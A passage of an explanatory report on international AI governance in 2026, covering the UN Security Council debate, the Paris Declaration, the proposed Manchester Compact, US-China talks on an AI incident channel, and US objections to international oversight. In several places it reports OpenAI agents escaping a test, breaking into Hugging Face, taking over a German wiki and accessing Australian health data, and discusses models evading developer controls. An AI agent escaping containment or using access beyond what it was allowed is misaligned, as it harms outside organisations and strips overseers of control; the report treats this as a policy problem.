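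Neither the United States nor China signed. Stanciuc noted that Britain, France, India and Japan were also missing. The signatories could therefore require little of the leading developers directly. The European Union is the main exception, because it already imposes obligations on companies that sell the most capable models in its market. An institution founded by these governments alone could set standards and run tests for buyers, but it would depend on foreign companies for access to most of the models it wanted to examine.

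### The Security Council on 23 September

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the September 2026 General Assembly debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Trump addressed the Assembly on 22 September. That month, the US government adopted "super intelligence" as its official name for AI, and it uses the term for ordinary systems as well as for AI far beyond human ability.

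The next day France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened ministers to discuss frontier models. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. To justify bringing commercial software before a body responsible for peace and security, France argued that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain, particularly in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. In earlier debates, Brazil and Russia had questioned the Council's role.

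Altman and Amodei both testified. In 2023, Anthropic's Jack Clark had stressed the lack of testing methods, but this time the company heads asked governments to act. Swartz (2026), in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*, reported that they believed the growing danger now demanded global government intervention instead of self-regulation, and noted that this put them directly at odds with Trump's opposition to regulation. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) described the company heads as pleading with the UN to control the technology they were building.

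Such requests can serve a company's interests, as Vance had argued in Paris. Altman was speaking two months after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and it may have suited the company to present the problem as one for governments. That would not make him wrong, though, and an outside body had documented the main incident. An executive from Hugging Face also addressed the Council.

Of Amodei's requests, the ban on using AI to develop biological weapons was closest to what the US government had already supported, since Trump had offered in 2025 to lead enforcement of the existing ban on those weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop them by any method, so a new ban would add little unless it also required AI developers to stop their models from helping private individuals do so.

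Yoshua Bengio, who had briefed the Council in 2025, warned it about AI that operates independently of human control. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) quoted him as describing a danger that "none can contain alone". Because the harm can cross borders, his point applies to powerful states too. The United States can regulate OpenAI, but doing so cannot stop a Chinese model from attacking American networks.

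Kratsios replied that international dialogue on AI, in the Council or anywhere else, "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This differed slightly from his earlier speeches. In New Delhi in February, he had rejected global governance outright and criticised the UN Global Dialogue. Now he accepted that governments would talk, but objected to what the talks might lead to. The change may reflect the administration's own diplomacy, since it had just agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents. It also fits the February vote against the UN Scientific Panel's first members, which seemed to be motivated by worry about later steps.

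Other governments cannot easily answer an objection to drift. They can limit what an institution does today, for instance with a charter that excludes inspections, but they cannot prove that its members will never change the charter. Requiring unanimous agreement for new powers would come close to such a guarantee, because it would give Washington a veto over any expansion.

China called for shared global governance. The Center on International Cooperation described China and the United States as answering "from opposite positions", which was true of their views on the UN's role. They differed less in practice. China had praised the UN's role in previous Council debates without offering to open its own laboratories, and in September neither country joined the Finnish-Norwegian list.

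### Paris, Oslo and Bridgetown

Several governments that had not signed the September call supported parts of it in November. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. The signatories included Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone, which had not signed the September call, and Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, which had.

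Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, although the US government did not. The other companies were Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Mistral AI and Synthesia. The list does not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

The Paris signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of test methods. They also want reporting arrangements that let companies and governments warn each other quickly about serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

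Developers agreed to install ways of shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", which goes further than anything in the September call. Such a mechanism addresses both the July escape and Amodei's concern about models that help build their successors inside a company. Its value depends on the model staying within the developer's control, however, because the developer cannot switch off a copy that has reached someone else's computers or open-weight parameters that users have already downloaded.

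Other promises are more guarded. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company that already admits evaluators may not have to change much. National authorities would set or recognise the safety standards. The only international mechanism the signatories considered was one for reporting incidents, and they would only explore whether it would help.

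This left the Paris text closer to the American position than the September call had been. It proposes national standards, voluntary cooperation and no new regulator, all of which the Carolina Principles allow. It differs from the American position in its long account of severe risks and its support for legal frameworks that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders. American companies could face claims abroad under such laws, which may be one reason for Washington's absence, but the administration's general dislike of safety declarations would also explain it.

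Three days later Britain and Norway announced closer work on AI in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Norway's national AI hub will seek cooperation with Britain's AI Security Institute on testing models, and the two governments will explore joint work on international oversight of advanced systems. The statement is not binding, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026), though the two countries hope to follow it with a more specific memorandum. Britain had not joined the September call, but the statement shows that it was willing to discuss oversight with one of the call's leaders.

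On 23 November Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres told reporters there that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", and called for a multilateral framework to manage its risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted member states to develop it within a year and put credible, independent oversight in place. But the UN's news service, carried in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), said he asked them to begin discussions. Developing a framework within a year would be quick compared with the founding of the IAEA. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to pursue it.

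The Bridgetown participants were also concerned about who gets to use AI. They proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for regional pools of AI chips, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said each country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She also reported that participants wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. For a small state, access to AI and control over it are related, because a government without chips or trained staff cannot check what a supplier tells it about a model.

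### The Manchester Compact

In the week of the September call, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. On 30 November he named the plan and gave some details, which the UK Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that the world could be close to a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction.

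The proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham did not propose an international inspectorate, and a compact could be anything from a summit declaration to a treaty. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

| Text or proposal | Supporters | Checks on frontier models | New international body |
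|---|---|---|---|
| Chapel Hill statement, 2 September | G20 ministers who attended | None specified | None; national sovereignty over governance |
| Call for Control, 21 September | 20 states and the European Commission | Tests before release and independent evaluation | UN members to explore one |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies | Independent evaluation, overseen by national authorities | None; possible mechanism for incident reports |
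| Guterres in Bridgetown, 23 November | The UN Secretary-General | Credible, independent evaluation | Independent oversight, in a form not yet defined |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Britain, as proposer | Independent checks | None announced |

Human control is the easiest of the Compact's subjects to agree on, because a government can endorse it without changing any company's behaviour. Independent checks are harder to agree on. The Compact would resemble what CAISI already does under voluntary agreements if American institutes and evaluators carried out the checks in the United States. But Washington would probably see a right of access for foreign or international evaluators as the drift that Kratsios had warned about.

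Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Agreeing on principles first might help him avoid imposing duties on companies in Britain that their competitors don't face. But it could also leave Britain waiting for American consent before it regulates at home, and it gives up the chance to show other governments a working law.

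### Preparing for Miami

G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The United States opened negotiations in September by asking for no new AI bodies, and Stan expected other members to spend the three months before the summit negotiating against that position. Leaders can draw on the Chapel Hill statement, whose wording ministers have already accepted. Their main choice is whether to repeat its sentence on national sovereignty, strengthen it into a rejection of new institutions, or add something about oversight and incidents.

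A rejection would be difficult for many G20 members to accept. Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa, Turkey and the European Commission have asked the UN to explore an international institution. Britain, France and Japan did not sign that appeal, but they joined Canada in signing the Paris Declaration. Eight of the G20's 19 member states, plus the European Union, have therefore signed at least one of the two texts since September. South Africa may have no seat in Miami if Trump keeps to his decision not to invite it.

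The G20 usually adopts declarations by consensus, so Washington can block an endorsement of a new body and other members a ban on new ones. They might leave the subject out, or the United States could publish a chair's statement in its own name. Leaders made an exception to consensus in Johannesburg in November 2025, when they adopted a declaration despite a US boycott of the summit, but working around the American position will be much harder at a meeting that Trump hosts.

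Stan argues that G20 wording matters even though the group cannot compel anyone, because national regulators treat it as a guide to what they may do. The 2019 principles give this only limited support, since the European Union later passed a far stricter AI law than they required. The wording matters more for the next G20 presidency, because Burnham would find it easier to build his Compact on the Chapel Hill sentence, which leaves room for new institutions, than on a Miami declaration that rejected them.

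## Talks between the United States and China on AI safety

The Trump administration and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. That same month, American officials asked the G20 not to create any new AI bodies. Before then, the United States and China had held only one formal dialogue on AI, in 2024. Nothing they have published since gives either government a right to examine the other's developers.

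Press reports often describe as agreed what only one government has stated, so it helps to keep the two apart.

| Meeting | In both governments' written accounts | From one side only |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | AI brings opportunities and risks | American complaint about Chinese misuse of AI; Chinese complaint about American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nothing of importance |
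| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI talks | China: the leaders agreed to hold a government dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | White House: both sides will use the term "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing on military AI | Trump on guardrails, Xi on human control, Bessent on military decisions |

### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of who handles AI in each government, records that officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. China sent its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania instead of its arms control department.

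The two governments' separate accounts of the meeting both acknowledged that AI brings opportunities and serious risks, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no substantive agreement in them and compared the meeting to setting a table. The Americans raised misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, so export controls were part of the talks from the start.

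The two governments later agreed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs, but it never took place. Asia Society mainly blames the choice of people. The diplomats and White House staff who ran the Geneva channel lacked the technical skill to assess frontier models and had no authority over them, and the channel lapsed when the presidency changed hands. This explanation has some support, because the AI Safety Institute, which did have technical staff, survived the same transition under a new name. But better experts might not have saved the talks. A simpler explanation is that Trump took office only eight months after Geneva, Washington tightened its chip controls again in December 2024, and the new president's first AI order was about dominance.

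On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. In mid-2026 Asia Society still called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The understanding covers the decision to use a weapon but not the information behind it. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president with full control of the decision could still make a terrible one. Neither government can check how the other has set up its command systems. The United States had already made the same pledge in 2022, so it gave up nothing new and gained a matching statement from China.

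### The trade negotiators take over

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, but their governments did not begin an AI dialogue afterwards. The two presidents returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that they had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The US government issued no matching statement at the time, which Asia Society took as a sign that the American side was less ready.

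It took four more months to hold a meeting. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the talks would take place before Xi's visit to Washington, though nobody had set a date. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue while incidents involving frontier systems multiplied.

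By then trade officials were in charge of the subject, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American trade team and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese one. Analysts at Fudan University thought this was practical because the trade teams already met often and had a stable channel. They expected the AI talks to turn towards export controls as a result.

Bessent has the president's confidence, which the Geneva delegation lacked. But his staff is small and the Treasury does not usually play a major role on AI, according to Asia Society. On the Chinese side, He's negotiators cannot give orders to the military, security services or industrial planners. Someone above the negotiators would have to push through any agreement that required any of those agencies to change what they do.

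### What the two sides wrote down in September

Bessent and He met in New York during the week of Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry called it the countries' first dialogue on AI, presumably meaning the first under Trump. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

Trump sounded much less interested. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, hours before his own talks with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China's position was the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Later that day, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and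 China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, concluded that the administration's public posture did not fully match its private diplomacy. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reported that, by China's account, Xi also proposed working together to prevent the misuse of AI, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim about China's position.

The written results on AI are short. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet on the visit, announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes the same two items, seventh on its list.

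The American and Chinese texts differ slightly. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese list keeps "AI". The next exchange was due "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one. China's list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, a separate project that ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reported.

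### How an incident channel works

Neither government has published rules for the AI channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone," and the older channels show what the two governments have to settle.

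The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, was a pair of teleprinter links, not a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, so translators had time to work and leaders did not have to improvise. Neither side was obliged to send a message in any particular event. Leaders used the hotline when they thought silence was dangerous, as in the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when the United States explained its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean.

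A 1971 agreement added a requirement that each side immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Since 1988, staff in both capitals have exchanged routine notices around the clock, including advance warning of missile tests.

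The US and Soviet navies made an agreement in 1972, after years of near-collisions. It gave captains rules for keeping clear of each other and signals for announcing their maneuvers. The navies sent complaints through naval attachés, and their officers met every year to review incidents.

An AI channel would involve more steps, because private companies run most of the systems. If an American developer's agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and broke into a Chinese bank, the company would have to notice and tell a federal agency. Officials would decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. If it was, they would tell Beijing, as far as they knew, what the agents were attacking, how to recognise them, and that nobody had ordered the attack. Chinese engineers could then block the agents, and Chinese leaders would have a reason not to retaliate. The Center for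 International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing says a main reason for keeping channels open is that each government could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

Washington cannot warn Beijing about an incident that a company has not disclosed, and OpenAI did not disclose the episode in which its agents took over a German wiki. A government may also withhold a warning to protect a secret programme. Bessent described the American proposal as having a threshold limited to national security. That could exclude a model that evades its developer's controls without harming anyone outside the company, a case safety researchers would very much want to know about.

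The country receiving a message may also be unable to verify it. A country notified of a missile test can watch the launch by satellite, but if it is told that rogue AI agents are attacking its banks by accident, it may have no independent way to distinguish that from a deliberate attack disguised as an accident. The channel works best between governments that have already exchanged enough technical detail to make a false report risky, and the United States and China have hardly begun to do so.

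A communication channel cannot make the other government answer. China suspended several military contacts in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The closest precedent, a hotline for cybercrime cases that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on in 2015, is also discouraging. They agreed at the same time not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking that promise.

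An AI channel between two governments would leave out all others, including Australia's, whose health statistics an OpenAI agent had accessed. In the Security Council that week, Dario Amodei had asked for smaller agreements and ways to verify them, followed by a global alert system. Sam Altman had asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Two months earlier he had said that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail. It is unclear whether his position had changed.

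China's official account of the meeting is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In it, Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account attributes this view to Xi alone. It uses "the two sides agreed" for a plan to build a stable relationship, but not for AI. It does not mention guardrails, military AI or the incident channel, and it records no session of the new dialogue, although one was due that month. The Korea Times had guessed in September that the promised exchange was the presidents' own meeting.

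Bessent made the most specific claim, in a television interview the next day reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then narrowed this to "major military actions" and later to the launch of a "major military operation".

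"Any military decision" would cover a drone choosing a target in a border skirmish, but "major military operation" probably would not. "Involved" is weaker than the "control" of the Lima statement, because an officer who approved a list of targets a week before a strike was involved in the strike. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. No written statement released after the talks contains it.

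Bessent was close to the talks and may well have reported accurately what Trump and Xi said to each other. But Chinese officials did not publish an agreement on military AI, although they had every chance to and it would have suited Xi's theme of human control. They may not have wanted to constrain their own armed forces, or the exchange may have been looser than Bessent made it sound. An unwritten understanding would also match the position of the United States, which accepts human judgement as a principle for autonomous weapons but not as a treaty obligation.

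### Chips on the same table

American limits on chip sales to China have repeatedly come up alongside the AI talks. Before the Beijing summit, debate centred on whether Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, would travel with Trump, according to Fudan University. In September, Xi's main requests included looser chip controls, Roytburg reported.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules again to cover data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip China could buy, and only under licence. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few of them as they tried to develop their own. The meeting still went ahead, so the two governments can evidently talk about AI risks while disagreeing over chips. Analysts quoted in CNA's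 *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) were unsure how long this would last, given the new restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal.

If the same negotiators handle both AI incidents and chip controls, they may trade one for the other. China could make its cooperation on incidents conditional on access to chips, or suspend the channel after the next round of controls, as it suspended military contacts in 2022. Washington could offer chips in return for limits on Chinese developers. There is no sign that it has done so. Amodei wants a deal with China but also wants to keep the controls.

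The controls also create suspicion over technical questions. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers want access to the systems whose safety they are meant to assess. That is a reasonable request for a tester to make, but people in Washington can see it as an attempt to get American technology. The controls affect who can attend the talks, too. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the institutions skilled in testing models, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025.

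Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he is right, chip controls are a safety measure and an agreement is secondary. Better American models would probably help stop such attacks, but a lead does not protect against accidents that begin in American laboratories, as the worst incident of 2026 did.

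### Restraint or crisis management

One interpretation of these talks is that Washington will accept restraint when it deals directly with its rival. On this reading, it values a promise from China but rejects rules written by 193 governments, most of which have no frontier developers. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) makes a security case for this approach, arguing that the United States can benefit from safety talks without trusting China, sharing models with it or slowing down. The Lima statement and Bessent's account of Shenzhen are both consistent with this interpretation. So is the contrast with December 2025, when the United States voted against a General Assembly demand for human control of nuclear command systems, though the president had changed since Lima.

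The weakness of this interpretation is that the United States has not given anything up, whereas in 1987 it agreed to destroy missiles. Both the Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, repeated existing American policy.

The published texts fit crisis management better than oversight of AI developers. The governments agreed to exchange views and to warn each other when something goes wrong. They did not agree that any company should test a model, delay a release or give an evaluator access. A government can want such a channel while opposing all oversight of developers, just as the United States and the Soviet Union kept a hotline while building more nuclear weapons.

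But crisis management can lead to broader agreements. The hotline opened in the same summer that the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the first limits on missile launchers followed in 1972. The hotline did not cause the test ban, which diplomats had been negotiating since 1958, but after the Cuban missile crisis leaders on both sides wanted both. The Atlantic Council hedged in the same way before the September summit in *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose full title adds "Don't count them out either". An expert quoted in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, also drew the Cold War parallel and wanted cooperation limited to shared risks. His list of risks and remedies included "model safety testing", which would involve AI developers.

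Asia Society expects the work to take one to two years and to produce, at best, several modest parallel arrangements: contacts between technical experts, political supervision, and narrow measures on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Measures on loss of control over AI would come only in the most optimistic case. Weapons may be the easiest topic to start with, because neither government wants chatbots to help terrorist groups. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in classified settings since April 2024, and a safety framework that Chinese standards bodies updated in September 2025 lists the same kinds of misuse.

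Each side would still need a body to do the testing, and the two obvious candidates are not equivalent. CAISI has the expertise but no power over releases. Its new head lost the job in April 2026 after four days because of his earlier work at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing evaluations temporarily. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes and does not test models itself. A US order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, but they can decline. Bessent therefore could not truthfully guarantee to China that every American frontier model had passed a test.

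Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs still unsettled. There is still no public definition of what counts as an incident for the incident channel.

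## Why the US government resists, and how strong its reasons are

American officials have rarely set out a full case against international oversight of AI. Michael Kratsios's speech to the Security Council in September 2025 took less than five minutes, as the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* noted approvingly. He and his colleagues have given their reasons piecemeal, in that speech, a few others, the AI Action Plan and a statement to a UN disarmament committee. Some are good reasons to oppose an agency that could halt an American model, but much weaker reasons to oppose a panel of scientists or a shared system for reporting incidents.

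### Accountability to American voters and courts

When Kratsios said in New Delhi that AI governance "must be local", he was making a point about accountability. Americans who dislike a federal rule can vote out the people who made it or challenge it in court. They could do neither with an international inspectorate. The UN, for example, is immune from lawsuits in national courts. In 2010 its peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, starting an epidemic that killed nearly 10,000 people, and American judges dismissed the victims' case because of that immunity. A company might likewise be unable to sue an international AI agency that blocked its model by mistake.

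But an agency does not need that kind of power. The American law that implements the chemical weapons treaty lets a company refuse to admit international inspectors until the government obtains a warrant. The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 would leave an American regulator in charge of American companies. Under either arrangement, voters and courts keep control over whoever enforces the rules.

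Accountability to Americans also does nothing for people in other countries whom American models affect. The Australians whose health statistics an OpenAI agent accessed cannot vote in US elections. In *美国AI治理缘何陷入分歧*, an article for a Chinese state newspaper on why American AI governance is divided, Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University asked who had authorised a few companies to decide which models the public may use, and who holds them responsible. Xiao did not ask the same about Chinese companies.

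Spain's prime minister answered Kratsios in 2025 by defending the UN's legitimacy, according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. American officials could fairly reply that many UN member governments don't answer to voters. Such governments also appeal to sovereignty. At the Security Council debate where Kratsios praised the independence of nations, Russia's delegate asked for "respect for state sovereignty" in the UN's work on AI, according to the UN transcript.

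### The cost to innovation

Kratsios has warned against letting AI go the way of nuclear power, which he called "a foundation for a future of abundance, abandoned and left unrealized". Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). If AI is worth that much, a rule that delays it by even a year means losing a great deal. A global rule would also leave people unable to look abroad and see what they are missing, as they can when only their own country regulates badly.

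Badly targeted rules can do harm. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists estimated in 2022 that the European Union's data protection law had driven about a third of apps out of the Google Play store and halved the number of new ones. But that law applies to almost any business that handles personal data, including one-person app developers who could not afford to comply, while most proposed rules for frontier models would cover a handful of very rich companies.

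The comparison with nuclear power is a weak argument against international oversight. France and the United States both belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but France built more than 50 reactors, most of them after the 1973 oil crisis, while American utilities were cancelling theirs. National policy and construction costs made the difference. Accidents also badly damaged the industry. Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, and a serious AI accident could turn the public against AI in a similar way.

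Kratsios accepts part of this. In New Delhi he said that lack of trust was one of two main limits on American use of AI, and that earning trust required policies to protect the public. He wants those policies to come from Congress and each industry's regulators. Since he supports some domestic rules, the cost of regulation alone cannot explain why he rejects international ones.

### Chinese influence and censorship

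Authoritarian governments do use the UN to write rules that suit them. In 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with the United States voting against, to begin work on a cybercrime treaty that Russia had proposed. Five years later the Assembly adopted the treaty by consensus, although human rights groups warned that governments could use its surveillance powers against dissidents. Chinese companies have proposed standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, whose standards many poorer countries adopt as policy.

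China says it would accept oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). American officials can take this as a warning, because China has more reliable support among developing countries than the United States does, and each country has one vote in the General Assembly.

But staying away makes the problem worse. In 2022 Washington campaigned hard for Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American candidate to lead the International Telecommunication Union, and she beat a Russian by 139 votes to 25. She replaced a Chinese official. A charter can also protect a minority, for instance by requiring the consent of the leading AI powers for any new obligation. The UN Scientific Panel, which the United States voted against, has 40 members, with no more than two from any country.

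A related worry is censorship, which US officials raised before this administration. In July 2023 Biden's diplomats warned the Security Council against using AI to censor or repress people, as ThePrint reported. Kratsios fears that officials will use safety as a pretext for "tyrannical control". This fear has some basis. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and many governments, some of them democratic, want international action against false information. An agency with power over dangerous models might gradually acquire power over the content that models produce.

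Americans have strong legal protection at home against speech restrictions imposed by treaty. The Supreme Court held in the 1950s that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights, and in 1992 the Senate attached a condition protecting free speech to a UN human rights treaty. These protections don't cover what companies do voluntarily, so a developer might apply a foreign speech rule to all its users because one version of a model is cheaper to run than two. But the main proposals for frontier oversight concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and OpenAI's founders explicitly left each country to decide what an AI may say.

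This danger could also come from sources other than international bodies. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

### Binding only the honest party

The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) calls UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive" and complains of "persistent non-compliance by certain states" with arms treaties. It does not connect the two points, but together they make the best American argument. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspectors, and when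 other governments tried to add inspections in 2001, George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft because it thought inspectors would miss cheaters and expose American companies' secrets.

An AI agreement could go wrong in the same way. Courts, journalists and employees who speak out make it harder for American companies to cheat, and a secret laboratory in an authoritarian state would face fewer of these checks. If both countries promised not to train models above a certain size and only one kept the promise, the other could take the lead.

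Verification does not have to be perfect to be useful, though. Suppose that inspectors and intelligence agencies together had a 30 per cent chance each year of discovering a hidden project, and that each year's chance was independent of the last. A project that took three years would escape notice about a third of the time:

0.7³ ≈ 0.34

Whether that is good enough depends on what the honest party has given up. A one-in-three chance of losing the lead in superintelligence might well be unacceptable. But if the agreement only requires governments to report serious incidents, the United States loses little when China breaks it, because reporting incidents would not slow American developers. A country can also leave an agreement once it catches the other side cheating, as the United States did in 2019 when it left its 1987 missile treaty over Russian violations.

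The disarmament statement also predicted that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements", and Trump has offered to lead work on an AI system for verifying the biological weapons ban. If the administration believes AI can help verify arms control agreements, it has a reason to fund research on verifying agreements about AI too.

### Whether the UN could keep up

Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have not produced a treaty, which gives Kratsios reason to distrust "bureaucratic management" of a technology that changes every few months. The UN has few engineers who could evaluate a frontier model and cannot pay what developers pay. After the Council's September 2025 debate, the Stimson Center found that states disagreed about what role the Council should have and raised such varied concerns that the Council would need to narrow its focus.

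Governments can move faster when the leading powers want them to. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985. By September 1987 governments had agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible, and Ronald Reagan's administration was among its strongest supporters. The UN Scientific Panel produced its first report within five months of its appointment. Talks on autonomous weapons have been slow partly because states that don't want a treaty, including the United States, can block one, so Washington can't use that delay as independent evidence that the UN is incapable.

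An international oversight body could get expertise from national institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which already tests American models, much as WTO panels rely on outside experts. The objection about speed is stronger, but it applies more to fixed technical rules in a treaty than to a body that can revise its standards.

### The claim that national agencies are enough

Trump's alternative to international oversight is the Justice Department, which he told the General Assembly would watch AI closely. He would handle problems through the existing legal system instead of new international rules, according to *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (Jeong, 2026). Kratsios would also rely on each industry's regulators, and he told the Security Council that military uses of AI would meet American legal standards for privacy and civil liberties. Much of this is sensible for ordinary products.

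Prosecutors, however, mostly act after the harm is done, and they need a defendant. The main American hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and it is not obvious that any person intended OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Justice Department can indict a laboratory in China but cannot bring it to trial.

CAISI would be a better candidate than the Justice Department, but it cannot stop a release. In June, a security concern arose about an American company's model. If national agencies were adequate, they should have been able to handle it.

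### Eighteen days in June

In early June 2026, Trump signed his order on voluntary testing before release. Anthropic released Fable 5 widely the following week. Fable was a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company had restricted to a small number of users because of its hacking ability (Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline*, 2026).

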